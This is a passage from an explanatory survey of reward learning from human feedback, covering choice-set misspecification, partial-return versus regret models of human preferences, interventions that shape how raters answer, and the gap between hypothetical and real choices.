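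These findings seem to contradict ReQueST's because the two lines of work measure different things. Hu and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a robot that is learning to pick up blocks while its overseer is asked about not harming people. They count the question as wasted because the answer doesn't help the robot grip anything. But anyone planning to let the robot near people would want that answer first. A learner that asks only about recent behaviour won't ask the question until the robot has done something harmful, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Hu and colleagues' benchmarks also test the agent only in environments like the one it trained in, and under that condition ReQueST lost its advantage on digits and navigation too.

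The behaviour a person has seen may also differ from what the agent currently does. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish feedback on observed behaviour from feedback on hypothetical behaviour, and assume that observed behaviour comes from the agent's policy. A ReQueST clip doesn't fit neatly into either group, since the person watches it but no agent produced it. An old clip from Hu and colleagues' store did come from the agent, but from a policy it no longer uses.

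A learner can ask about imagined trajectories that are still relevant. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) consider settings such as intensive care, where a learner has past records but can't experiment. Their method trains a world model on the records and works out which policies could still be the best, given the answers so far. It then simulates the two policies between which the person's preference is hardest to predict, and asks the person to compare the results. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, this method needed 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best possible score on a 100-point scale, while choosing the most uncertain pairs from the records needed 642.

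Pace and colleagues also penalise trajectories where the world model is unreliable, which has partly the same effect as λ. Performance fell when they left out this penalty in a small test. *OPRIDE* (2026) similarly chooses questions for what they reveal about the best policy rather than the whole reward function, much as Ellis and colleagues recommended for robots. In the navigation task, though, such a learner would have no reason to ask about the trap once it had found the goal, unless it took into account that the agent might later start beside the trap.

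## When the learner is wrong about which options the person had

A comparison of two clips specifies the person's options, but much other feedback does not. For example, an owner may push a robot's arm away from a vase or switch the robot off in a panic. To learn from either action, the robot has to guess what else the owner could have done.

### Treating all feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues propose that a learner treat every kind of feedback as a choice, an approach they call reward-rational choice. The learner needs a choice set, which contains the options the person could have chosen, and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The Boltzmann choice model then gives the probability that the person chooses each option.

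The off switch shows why the grounding function matters. A reward function scores trajectories, and pressing a button isn't a trajectory. But the owner could either press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the movement so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can therefore treat the press as a comparison and infer that standing still was better than its plan. Other feedback works in a similar way:

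| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two trajectories on the screen | that trajectory |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have shown | that trajectory |
| Praise or punishment | praise, punish | what the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| Proxy reward | every function the designer could have written | the behaviour it produces in training |
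| State of a room | every state people could have left it in | the past actions that lead to that state |

The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet looks untrodden, for example, people have probably been avoiding it.

Unseen choice sets can make feedback more informative. Larian and colleagues explain that demonstrations did best when feedback was scarce because a demonstration counts as evidence against many alternatives at once, while an emergency stop counts against only one. But that evidence is sound only if the person really had those alternatives.

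### The peanuts the shopper didn't see

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the learner assumes the wrong set of options. In its example, a supermarket sells an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and a cheaper, plain packet that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot watching assumes that the shopper saw both.

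Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to be thrifty or to love flashy packaging, with these values:

| Packet | Value to a thrifty shopper | Value to a flashy-packaging lover |
|---|---|---|
| Flashy and expensive | 1 | 4 |
| Plain and cheap | 4 | 1 |

The shopper is in fact thrifty. With β equal to 1, a thrifty shopper who saw both packets would buy the flashy one 5% of the time, and a lover of flashy packaging would buy it 95% of the time. So the robot calculates

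P(loves flashy packaging) = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

With the correct choice set, which contains only the flashy packet, either kind of shopper was certain to buy it:

P(loves flashy packaging) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The robot should have learned nothing from the purchase. (If the shopper could also have bought nothing, which is worth 0 to either kind of shopper, the correct figure is 57%, because buying the packet is weak evidence of liking it.) More data make the mistake worse. If the shopper overlooks the plain packet again next week, the robot becomes 99.8% sure of a false conclusion.

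Infants seem to avoid this error. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes seven-month-olds who watched someone reach for a toy egg when a toy tree was also there. They looked longer when she later reached for the tree, as if they had expected her to prefer the egg. If only one toy is there at first, infants tend to look equally long whichever toy she reaches for later.

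Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) measured the effect experimentally in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had them make 50 choices among goods from the campus bookstore. Each screen showed only some of the ten goods, at random prices, and expensive goods were more likely to appear. One of each student's choices then became a real purchase.

An analysis that assumed students always saw all ten goods put the effect of price at less than a third of its true size. It implies that students would pick the cheaper of two otherwise equal goods 63% of the time if the prices differed by $10, while the analysis based on the goods shown on the screen implies 85%. Because one good rarely appeared, the first analysis also rated it much less attractive than the baseline good, although students liked it more.

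### Five kinds of mistake

Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes by whether the person had the best option and by how the two sets overlap. The best option here means the best one in either set. These examples all involve the thrifty shopper, and some add a stale packet that nobody would want:

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The learner's set | The shopper saw | The learner assumes |
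|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | leaves options out | plain, flashy | plain |
| A2 | yes | adds options | plain | plain, flashy |
| A3 | yes | does both | plain, stale | plain, flashy |
| B2 | no | adds options | flashy | flashy, plain |
| B3 | no | does both | flashy, stale | flashy, plain |

There is no class B1, because a learner that only leaves options out can't have added a best option the person lacked. The classes cover only mistakes the learner can't detect. If the person chooses something outside the learner's set, the learner can detect that the set is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

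A learner can do better by assuming the wrong set of options. In the A2 example, the shopper bought the only packet they saw, so the purchase is no evidence of their taste. A learner that assumes they turned down the flashy packet becomes 95% sure that they are thrifty, which happens to be true. It then buys them plain packets, worth 4. A learner with the correct set would still be undecided and, if it picked at random, would average 2.5. Freedman and colleagues measure regret against the learner with the correct set, so the regret here is −1.5. In the A1 example, the true and assumed sets are swapped, and the regret is +1.5.

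Their theorem generalises this. It assumes that the person would choose the same option from either set, and that each mistake is as likely as its mirror image. Let V(S) be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets the choice as coming from set S. Then

regret if the true set is X and the learner assumes Y = V(X) − V(Y)

regret if the true set is Y and the learner assumes X = V(Y) − V(X)

The two add up to zero, so the expected regret is zero. The person's choice has to be the same in both cases, or V would depend on the choice as well as on the interpretation. The choice is the same for A1 and A2 if people don't err, because both sets contain the best option and they pick it. It isn't the same for the original shopper, who would have bought the plain packet if they had noticed it.

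The symmetry assumption is also hard to satisfy. A designer who assumes that people considered every movement an arm can make will usually include too many options and rarely too few, so the mistakes don't cancel.

### Routes through lava

Freedman and colleagues tested the classes on four simulated 20-by-20 grids, with varying amounts of lava and a goal in one corner. The true reward depended on lava, reaching the goal and the number of steps. A simulated person showed the best route from their own set of options, and the learner interpreted it as a choice from a different set. Each class had 24 cases.

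| Class | Average regret |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 |
| A2 | −0.04 |
| A3 | −0.001 |
| B2 | 0.228 |
| B3 | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set of options often made no difference to how well the robot did. But the worst case in B3 had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

B3 is so much worse because it can completely reverse the preferences the learner infers. Suppose a person has only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner leaves out the worse route and adds several better ones. The person's choice is then the worst route in the learner's set, so the learner infers that the person likes lava and long walks. In B2 the learner's set still contains everything the person turned down, so the choice can't come last unless the person had only one option. The peanut shopper had only one option, which is why that example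 shows a reversal even though it belongs to B2.

In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues replaced the random sets with sets based on a plausible human bias. People may take "goal" to mean the place where a route ends, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended there. The learner's set also included one route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. Because the person never considered that route, they demonstrated a long one through some lava, and the learner inferred that they had rejected the lava-free one. Including the extra route led to a regret of 0.666.

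Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The average gain in A2 is weak support for this, since it is only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Avoiding B3 is a better reason. But a larger set also makes B2 more likely, so the advice limits the damage without preventing it. The errors about both the shopper and the person who stopped at the goal came from a set that was too large. The advice also rests on toy grids and mostly random sets, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge are unrealistic.

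### Working out what people could choose

With enough past choices, a learner may be able to infer which options the person had. If everyone sees every product, a standard choice model predicts that a small rise in A's price moves as many buyers from A to B as the same rise in B's price moves from B to A. If prices also affect what people notice, the two numbers differ, and the learner can use the difference to infer how likely people are to notice each product. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used this method to recover roughly the right price effect from the students' purchases alone, though they had the advantage of having generated the screens with the same kind of model they then fitted.

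Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proposes the simpler rule of counting only what a person has chosen before as their choice set. Guevara proves that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, provided that people make Boltzmann errors and their choice probabilities stay the same from one occasion to the next. If the peanut shopper has only ever bought the flashy packet, that packet is the only option in the set, so the learner draws no conclusion from the purchases rather than a false one.

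A robot that has seen only a few demonstrations can't use either method. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, consider experts who control an arm with a joystick that moves only some of its axes at a time, which makes their demonstrations slow and jerky. The paper's method ignores the expert's actions, learns how close each situation was to the finished task, and lets the robot look for faster ways to finish it. On a real arm, the robot moved an object into place in 12 seconds, while one that copied the expert took 100. But if the expert took a detour on purpose to keep the arm away from a person, the robot might make the opposite mistake, treating the detour as another limitation of the joystick and taking a shorter path.

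### When the options are on the screen

An explicit query avoids most of this guesswork, but only if the person sees the same options as the learner. They may miss something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models an answer as

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

where the default covers habits such as favouring the first option. An even split can mean that two options are close in value, or that they differ greatly in a way few people notice. A learner with one fixed β always assumes the first.

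Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three replies and C is the worst. For some values in the example, people prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easiest to spot next to B. If people compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. When all pairs are equally common, the standard model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first even though most people prefer A to B. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from language models, Xing found more circular patterns than chance would explain. Uneven attention or differences in voters' tastes could cause these patterns.

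People may also fill in something that the question leaves out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other more cautious, and both were legal. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Each group had 46 members after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups.

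Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched nothing. The analysis also used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. Still, everyone chose between the same kind of options, and beliefs about what the car could do changed their answers.

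This raises the question of which belief people should have. Knox and colleagues' regret measure compares a clip with perfect behaviour. Dandekar, Knox and colleagues instead compare it with whatever the person expects of the agent. In their simulations on a grid with cliffs, accurate expectations produced the best-trained agent at three of four levels of clumsiness. A labeller who expected perfect control favoured paths along the cliff edge, and a clumsy agent then fell off. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of questions, as long as the examples are representative.

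Designers can also ask people what they assumed. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) does this in surveys where people judge invented political candidates, asking for their best guess at a candidate's party. A letting agent could likewise ask a tenant what rent they had imagined for each flat.

We can only infer whether people discount options they think impossible, since Dandekar and colleagues showed only ordinary driving. A learner could easily fail to account for this. Suppose a tenant who hardly minds commuting (k = 1) is asked to choose between the imaginary flats (12, 4) and (6, 1). They decide that a flat of 120 square metres must be a mistake and pick the small one. In effect they had one option, like the peanut shopper. The gap in value is again 3, so the learner assigns a 95% probability to the tenant hating commuting (k = 3).

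Next month the options are (10, 3) and (7, 1), and the learner recommends (7, 1), as it would have without asking, so the question has only wasted the tenant's time. But if a later choice is between (12, 3) and (7, 1), the learner again recommends (7, 1), which is worth 6 to this tenant. If it had never asked, it would have recommended (12, 3), which is worth 9.

A button for "I wouldn't consider this one" would let the tenant correct the learner's choice set. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot check the set with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. But Guevara warns that asking people directly which options they considered also introduces biases.

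## A delivery game: asking about outcomes or about decisions

A person who sees the same two options as the learner may still judge them by a different standard than the learner assumes. In the example of the two cars near a brick wall, the answer depends on whether the person counts only what happens during the clips or judges the driving. A learner that assumes the wrong standard will misread a sincere answer. Its designer can change that assumption or try to get people to answer in the way the learner assumes.

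### Three ways to score a segment

Most learners assume that people compare partial returns:

partial return = sum of the rewards collected during the segment

The main alternative is regret. The earlier formula for it works only when moves have predictable results. The general version compares V\*(state), the most that perfect play could still collect, with Q\*(state, move), the most it could expect to collect after first making a particular move:

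regret = sum, over the moves in the segment, of V\*(state) − Q\*(state, move)

Each term is the expected loss from making that move instead of the best one, so perfect play has zero regret even if it is unlucky. A third score does count luck:

change in expected return = reward collected + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

If every move has a predictable result, this score is regret with the sign reversed. Whichever score people use, the Boltzmann choice model turns the difference between two segments' scores into a probability of choosing one over the other.

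The scores can easily disagree. Suppose that a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for each move, +1 for a coin, and +50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. The van starts five moves from the goal, so perfect driving would earn 50 − 5 = 45. In one segment, it drives three squares away from the goal and finds a coin on the last square. In the other, it drives three squares towards the goal.

| | Away, with a coin | Towards the goal |
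|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| V\*(end) | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |
| Change in expected return | −5 | 0 |

With β equal to 1, people who compare partial returns would choose the coin 73% of the time. People who compare regret would choose the route to the goal more than 99% of the time.

Regret and change in expected return differ only when moves have random results. Suppose the van is six moves from the goal, a position worth 44, and can enter a tunnel once, without penalty. It is equally likely to come out 2 moves from the goal (worth 48) or 20 moves away (worth 30), so entering is worth 39 on average. Entering therefore has a regret of 44 − 39 = 5, wherever the van comes out. The change in expected return is 4 if it comes out 2 moves away and −14 if it comes out 20 moves away.

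### Which score fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid with roadblocks, expensive brick roads and sheep. Hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the game. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, practised driving, and then compared short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The game made bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to find, so it didn't especially favour the regret model, which assumes that people recognise perfect play.

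The regret model still predicted the answers better, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. But neither model predicted individual answers well. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and the partial return model gave about 54%.

The choice of model mattered most when answers were scarce. With about 18 to 90 answers, a learner that assumed regret found a reward function that led to near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both learners always found one. But Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of answers purely to help the partial return learner. Without that batch, it did worse than a van that moved at random.

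It needed the help because, as with language-model replies, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the answers of people who compare partial returns. A learner that wrongly believes each move earns 1 instead of costing 1 adds 6 to both three-move segments. But a van that earned 1 for every move would avoid the goal and drive around forever. Only pairs in which one segment ends early can reveal the error. Regret doesn't have this problem, because adding the constant changes which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify the best behaviour, and that unlimited answers based on partial return sometimes do not.

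*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by partial return. The learner then mistakes how good a move is for how much reward it brings. In the example, it would give 0 to each move towards the goal, −2 to an ordinary move away, and −1 to the move that finds the coin. A van using those numbers as rewards would do well on this map, but it would still drive to the old address if the goal moved.

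Regret has its own weakness, which is that the learner has to know what the person thinks perfect play would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. A person who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot out on the right, near the treasure, will prefer to see it go left. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a different score:

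bootstrapped return = reward collected + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner infers both V and the reward function from the answers, so it can attribute the preference for going left to a mistaken belief. Under certain assumptions, this provably recovers what the person wants even if their beliefs are false. In chess, for example, people may often prefer positions where they have captured the opponent's queen, but only because they expect this to help them win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

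### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, take the opposite approach by trying to fit people's answers to the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) They tried three interventions, mostly in the same delivery game: showing people a score for each segment, training them to use a score, and changing only the question.

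The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the intended score. The last column compares how often the learned reward function led to near-optimal driving with the rate in the control group.

| Intervention | Intended score | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | better |
| Show the score | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | better |
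| Train people | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | poor |
| Train people | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
| Train people, then change the game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | better |
| Train people, then change the game | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |
| Change the question | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | better |
| Change the question | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
| Change the question, random tunnels | change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
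| Change the question, random tunnels | regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

Every rise of more than five percentage points was statistically significant, and none of the other differences was.

To test the effect of showing a score, the researchers showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 people its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the scores, but the scores had a large effect. This works only as a demonstration, because calculating either score requires the reward function that the learner is trying to discover.

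People don't always prefer the option with the higher displayed score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's total reward shown above it as a guide for close cases. For some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, since a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. The volunteers could judge the robot's movements by eye, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants had learned that the aim of the game was to maximise the score.

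### Training that did not carry over

Training doesn't require the researchers to know the reward function when they collect the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to work out the "score so far", which is the partial return, and ten others to work out the "biggest possible final score", which is the reward collected plus V\*(end). Both segments in a pair started from the same place, so the one with the higher possible final score had the lower regret. People practised on 12 pairs, with feedback on whether each preference was "correct", and the researchers warned them against using the other score. The participants then compared 50 pairs without help, as did ten people in a control group.

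Both groups' answers moved towards the intended score, but the learned reward improved only for the group trained on regret. Learning from the answers of people trained on partial return often failed, even though those answers fitted the partial return model well. The researchers suspected that the undetectable constant was the cause, because this time they had used mostly random segments and hadn't chosen pairs to expose it. When they added 50 pairs in which one segment reached the goal early, with answers supplied by a program, the partial return learner did better with every group's data. Training people to follow a model therefore doesn't make up for questions that leave part of the reward function undetermined.

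The researchers then tested whether the training would transfer. They trained new groups of ten in the delivery game, taught them a space game with different rewards, in which a ship had to reach Earth, and asked them for comparisons in the space game. Training on partial return carried over, but training on regret had no detectable effect on the answers.

Regret training did not make people's answers fit the regret model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people had just learned a second game. On scales from 1 to 7, people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and rated their ability to work out the score lower (4.6 against 6.0), but they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8). The control group's answers also fitted regret fairly well already, which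 left less room for improvement. The learned reward was still better after regret training, but with ten people per group, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Changing the wording is much cheaper than training. Nine people per group saw one of these questions above each pair:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
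- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about outcomes moved answers significantly towards partial return, though less than training had. The question about decisions made no significant difference. Both groups' answers led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's, but the regret result is again hard to interpret because the answers had barely changed.

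The null result for regret may mean that people already judge decisions when asked what they prefer. In the games without tunnels, 56% to 73% of the control groups' answers agreed with regret, compared with 49% to 60% for partial return. A designer could therefore keep the plain question and have the learner assume regret. The main drawback is that the learner must compute perfect play for each reward function it considers, whereas partial return needs only a sum.

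The wording had a less predictable effect when moves had random results. In a version of the game with tunnels, each group of ten people saw one of three questions: the plain question, the question about decisions, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The third was meant to make people consider both what the van had collected and where it ended up, since both affect the change in expected return. Neither the second nor the third question moved answers significantly towards its intended score. But the third had an unintended effect, making answers significantly more probable under the regret model. This may be a fluke, because the researchers ran many comparisons on small groups. If it is real, a designer can't tell from the wording alone which standard people will adopt.

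Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately collect both kinds of answer, since each provides information the other doesn't. People who judge outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and people who judge decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. One of Knox and colleagues' proofs shows why answers about decisions matter. Suppose a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins either 9 or 11, depending on the true reward function. It is worth taking only if the prize is 11. A person who never errs and judges only outcomes ranks winning above not playing, and not playing above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A designer therefore can't learn from these rankings whether to gamble, but could learn it from someone who judges the decision.

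### Measurement or manipulation?

An intervention that changes people's answers might also change what they want, or replace it with what the designer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's underlying reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to answer. Their reply is most convincing when the intervention changes the question. A diner can say that one dish tastes better and the other is healthier without changing their mind about either. Questions about "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" also differ in meaning, so we would expect a person with settled wants to answer them differently. The learner makes a mistake only if it interprets an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

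The reply is weaker for training. In the real comparisons, the people trained on partial return saw the question "which path has the highest score so far?", which anyone who knows the rewards can answer by calculation, instead of a question about preference. Asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the corresponding rule in the regret group. Some of them were evidently applying a rule they didn't fully accept. Their answers can still be useful evidence about rewards, as long as nobody presents them as verdicts on which path is better. Giving raters a rule about which path counts as better is a small example of a normative choice. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that instructions to raters carry such choices and that collecting human feedback is partly survey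 design.

The distinction between changing wants and changing answers also assumes that the wants exist beforehand. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. If so, a question about immediate outcomes may help to create the preference it is supposed to measure. They suggest that one sign of a genuine preference is that it stays the same when the question is put in an equivalent wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' shortlist of questions would allow such a test. They chose the wordings by a vote among themselves, and one rejected candidate for partial return was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" If people with the same goals answered that differently from the question about immediate outcomes, the wording would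 be affecting their answers in some way beyond telling them which standard to use.

The delivery game couldn't have detected a change in what people want, because the researchers assigned a value to every coin and sheep, taught participants these values in advance, and excluded anyone who failed a test on the rules. They needed to do this to check the answers against a known reward function, but it means that the reply about leaving the reward function alone remains an assumption. The same is true of the explanations in Merker and colleagues' study. The interventions might also have worked by teaching people the rewards better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better learning should have made the answers fit both models better, whereas the effect was mostly specific to the intended model.

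The small groups are a further reason for caution. The significance tests treated each answer as separate evidence, although up to 50 came from the same person, so one or two unusual people could have influenced a result. The researchers also excluded many people, sometimes unevenly across groups. In the wording experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people and settled for nine per group because they couldn't find a tenth for the regret question in time. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training. Everyone also received a fixed payment, so choosing the worse path didn't reduce their pay.

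## Moral dilemmas and money: hypothetical choices against real ones

The players of the delivery game earned the same whichever path they preferred. Most questions from a value learner are hypothetical in this sense, since the person neither gains nor loses anything directly by answering. Questions about feasible options can be hypothetical, as when a letting agent asks a tenant to choose between two vacant flats without offering a lease on either. But questions about idealised options have to be, because nobody can provide a flat that doesn't exist. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl could turn one of each student's choices into a real purchase only because the goods were in the bookstore. So if people answer differently when nothing is at stake, the difference will affect questions about idealised options in particular.

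### One mouse or five

Moral psychologists have long relied on the trolley problem, usually with five people on the trolley's current track and one on the other. Researchers can't stage this with people, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a version with mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*.

Students first read ten hypothetical dilemmas online and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one victim to save several. One to two weeks later, each came to the lab alone and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether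 they would press the button.

Of the 192 students who faced real cages, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the cages (p = 0.017). The online ratings predicted the imagined choice but not the real one. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the imagined version (p = 0.03) and by 1.35 in the real one (p = 0.41). Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour.

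That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The two odds ratios differ by only about 0.9 standard errors, so chance could easily explain why one was significant and the other wasn't. The ratings also predicted other things about the real decision. Students who had approved more of sacrificing one to save several pressed the button sooner and felt less doubt and discomfort.

The comparison between 16% and 34% has weaknesses too. The students who imagined the cages answered straight after the other dilemmas and without a countdown. The students in the lab were on average 55% sure that no shock would come, so for many of them the real choice was partly hypothetical. Allowing for their scepticism didn't change the results, however. A student who froze for 20 seconds was also counted as having refused on principle. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises treating action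 as a utilitarian answer and inaction as obedience to a moral rule.

Colman, Gold and Pulford responded in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointing out that they had already compared the two in 2014 and 2015. Bialek (2019) also responded, rejecting the idea that hypothetical dilemmas tell us little about moral decisions.

In an earlier experiment, according to Bostyn and colleagues, people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical one (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012, *What we say and what we do*). In both experiments, people inflicted harm more readily than the hypothetical answers suggested. Bostyn and colleagues speculate that people without experience of such situations misjudge what they would do, or that a wish to look virtuous influences hypothetical answers more than real choices. A learner trained on the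 hypothetical answers would learn a stricter rule against causing harm than people follow. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether people would afterwards stand by the rule or by their behaviour.

The mouse experiment compared imagined and real versions of one feasible choice, so it can't show whether strange options distort answers further. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests that they might, because extreme situations may prompt ways of thinking that people don't normally use. But it also reports that the usual pattern of answers to trolley problems stayed the same when researchers replaced the deaths with lost jobs, lost income or damaged property.

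### What people say they would pay

Economists have far more data on hypothetical choices, because they can compare what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. They call the difference hypothetical bias, and stated amounts are typically larger (Little, 2012).

Estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay vary a lot. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 159 comparisons from 50 papers and finds that stated payments were on average 3.2 times actual ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, with 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the ratio at about two. Across 83 comparisons that used the same method for stated and actual payments, the median ratio was only 1.35, so in half of them people overstated by 35% or less, if at all. A few very large ratios can raise an average without moving the median.

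The size matters to a learner. Suppose a balcony is really worth $150 a month to a tenant. The agent asks the tenant to choose between a flat at $1,000 and the same flat with a balcony at $1,250:

| How the tenant answers | Apparent value of the balcony | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| As if paying | $150 | no balcony |
| Overstating by 35% | about $200 | no balcony |
| Overstating by a factor of two | $300 | balcony |

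In the last case, the learner rents the flat with the balcony and the tenant loses $100 a month. The exaggeration would do no harm if both flats cost the same, because the tenant wants the balcony anyway. It also wouldn't change how a balcony ranks against a garage at the same price, if the tenant exaggerated the value of both equally. Exaggeration is a risk when a question weighs a benefit against a cost the person doesn't have to bear yet.

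*Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) finds that hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and real values, varies with how familiar the task is and with cues in the survey. A learner therefore can't correct stated values by dividing them all by the same ratio. The effect of familiarity matters for idealised options, since nobody has experience of buying something that doesn't exist.

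Researchers have tried several ways to reduce hypothetical bias. Some warn people about the bias before asking, which is called "cheap talk". Others use a certainty correction, asking people how sure they are and counting an unsure "yes" as a "no". Foster writes that earlier work offered no definitive insight into how to eliminate the bias reliably.

Another approach is to make the answers consequential. Little describes how the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves reject a simple division between hypothetical and actual choices. They focus instead on whether people think their answer could affect something they care about. People who think so have a reason to answer carefully, though not always truthfully. A tenant might say yes to the $1,250 flat to encourage the agent to find more flats with balconies, knowing that they can still refuse to sign. In a vote on whether a town should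 build a park and charge every household for it, a voter can't say yes without risking having to pay.

A value learner acts on what it infers, so even a question about imaginary flats can have consequences. The choice between (12, 4) and (6, 1) decided which real flat the learner would recommend next month. Telling the tenant this would give them a reason to take the commute seriously, but also a reason to exaggerate if they could turn down the recommendation without penalty.

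### Desirable later, difficult now

Some psychologists trace such distortions to how people picture distant things. Liberman and Trope (1998) distinguish an option's desirability (how good the result would be) from its feasibility (how easy it is to achieve). In one experiment, students chose real academic assignments that varied in interest and difficulty. Interest counted for more relative to difficulty when the assignment was far in the future than when it was close.

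Their explanation, construal level theory, is that people think about distant events in terms of purposes and about near events in terms of practical details. In another of the experiments, 32 people chose between descriptions of everyday activities, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for "locking a door". Those who imagined doing the activities next year chose the abstract descriptions more often than those who imagined doing them tomorrow. Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal* reports a similar shift in choices between a radio with good sound and a poor clock and one with poor sound and a good clock. The preference for good sound was stronger when the choice concerned the distant future.

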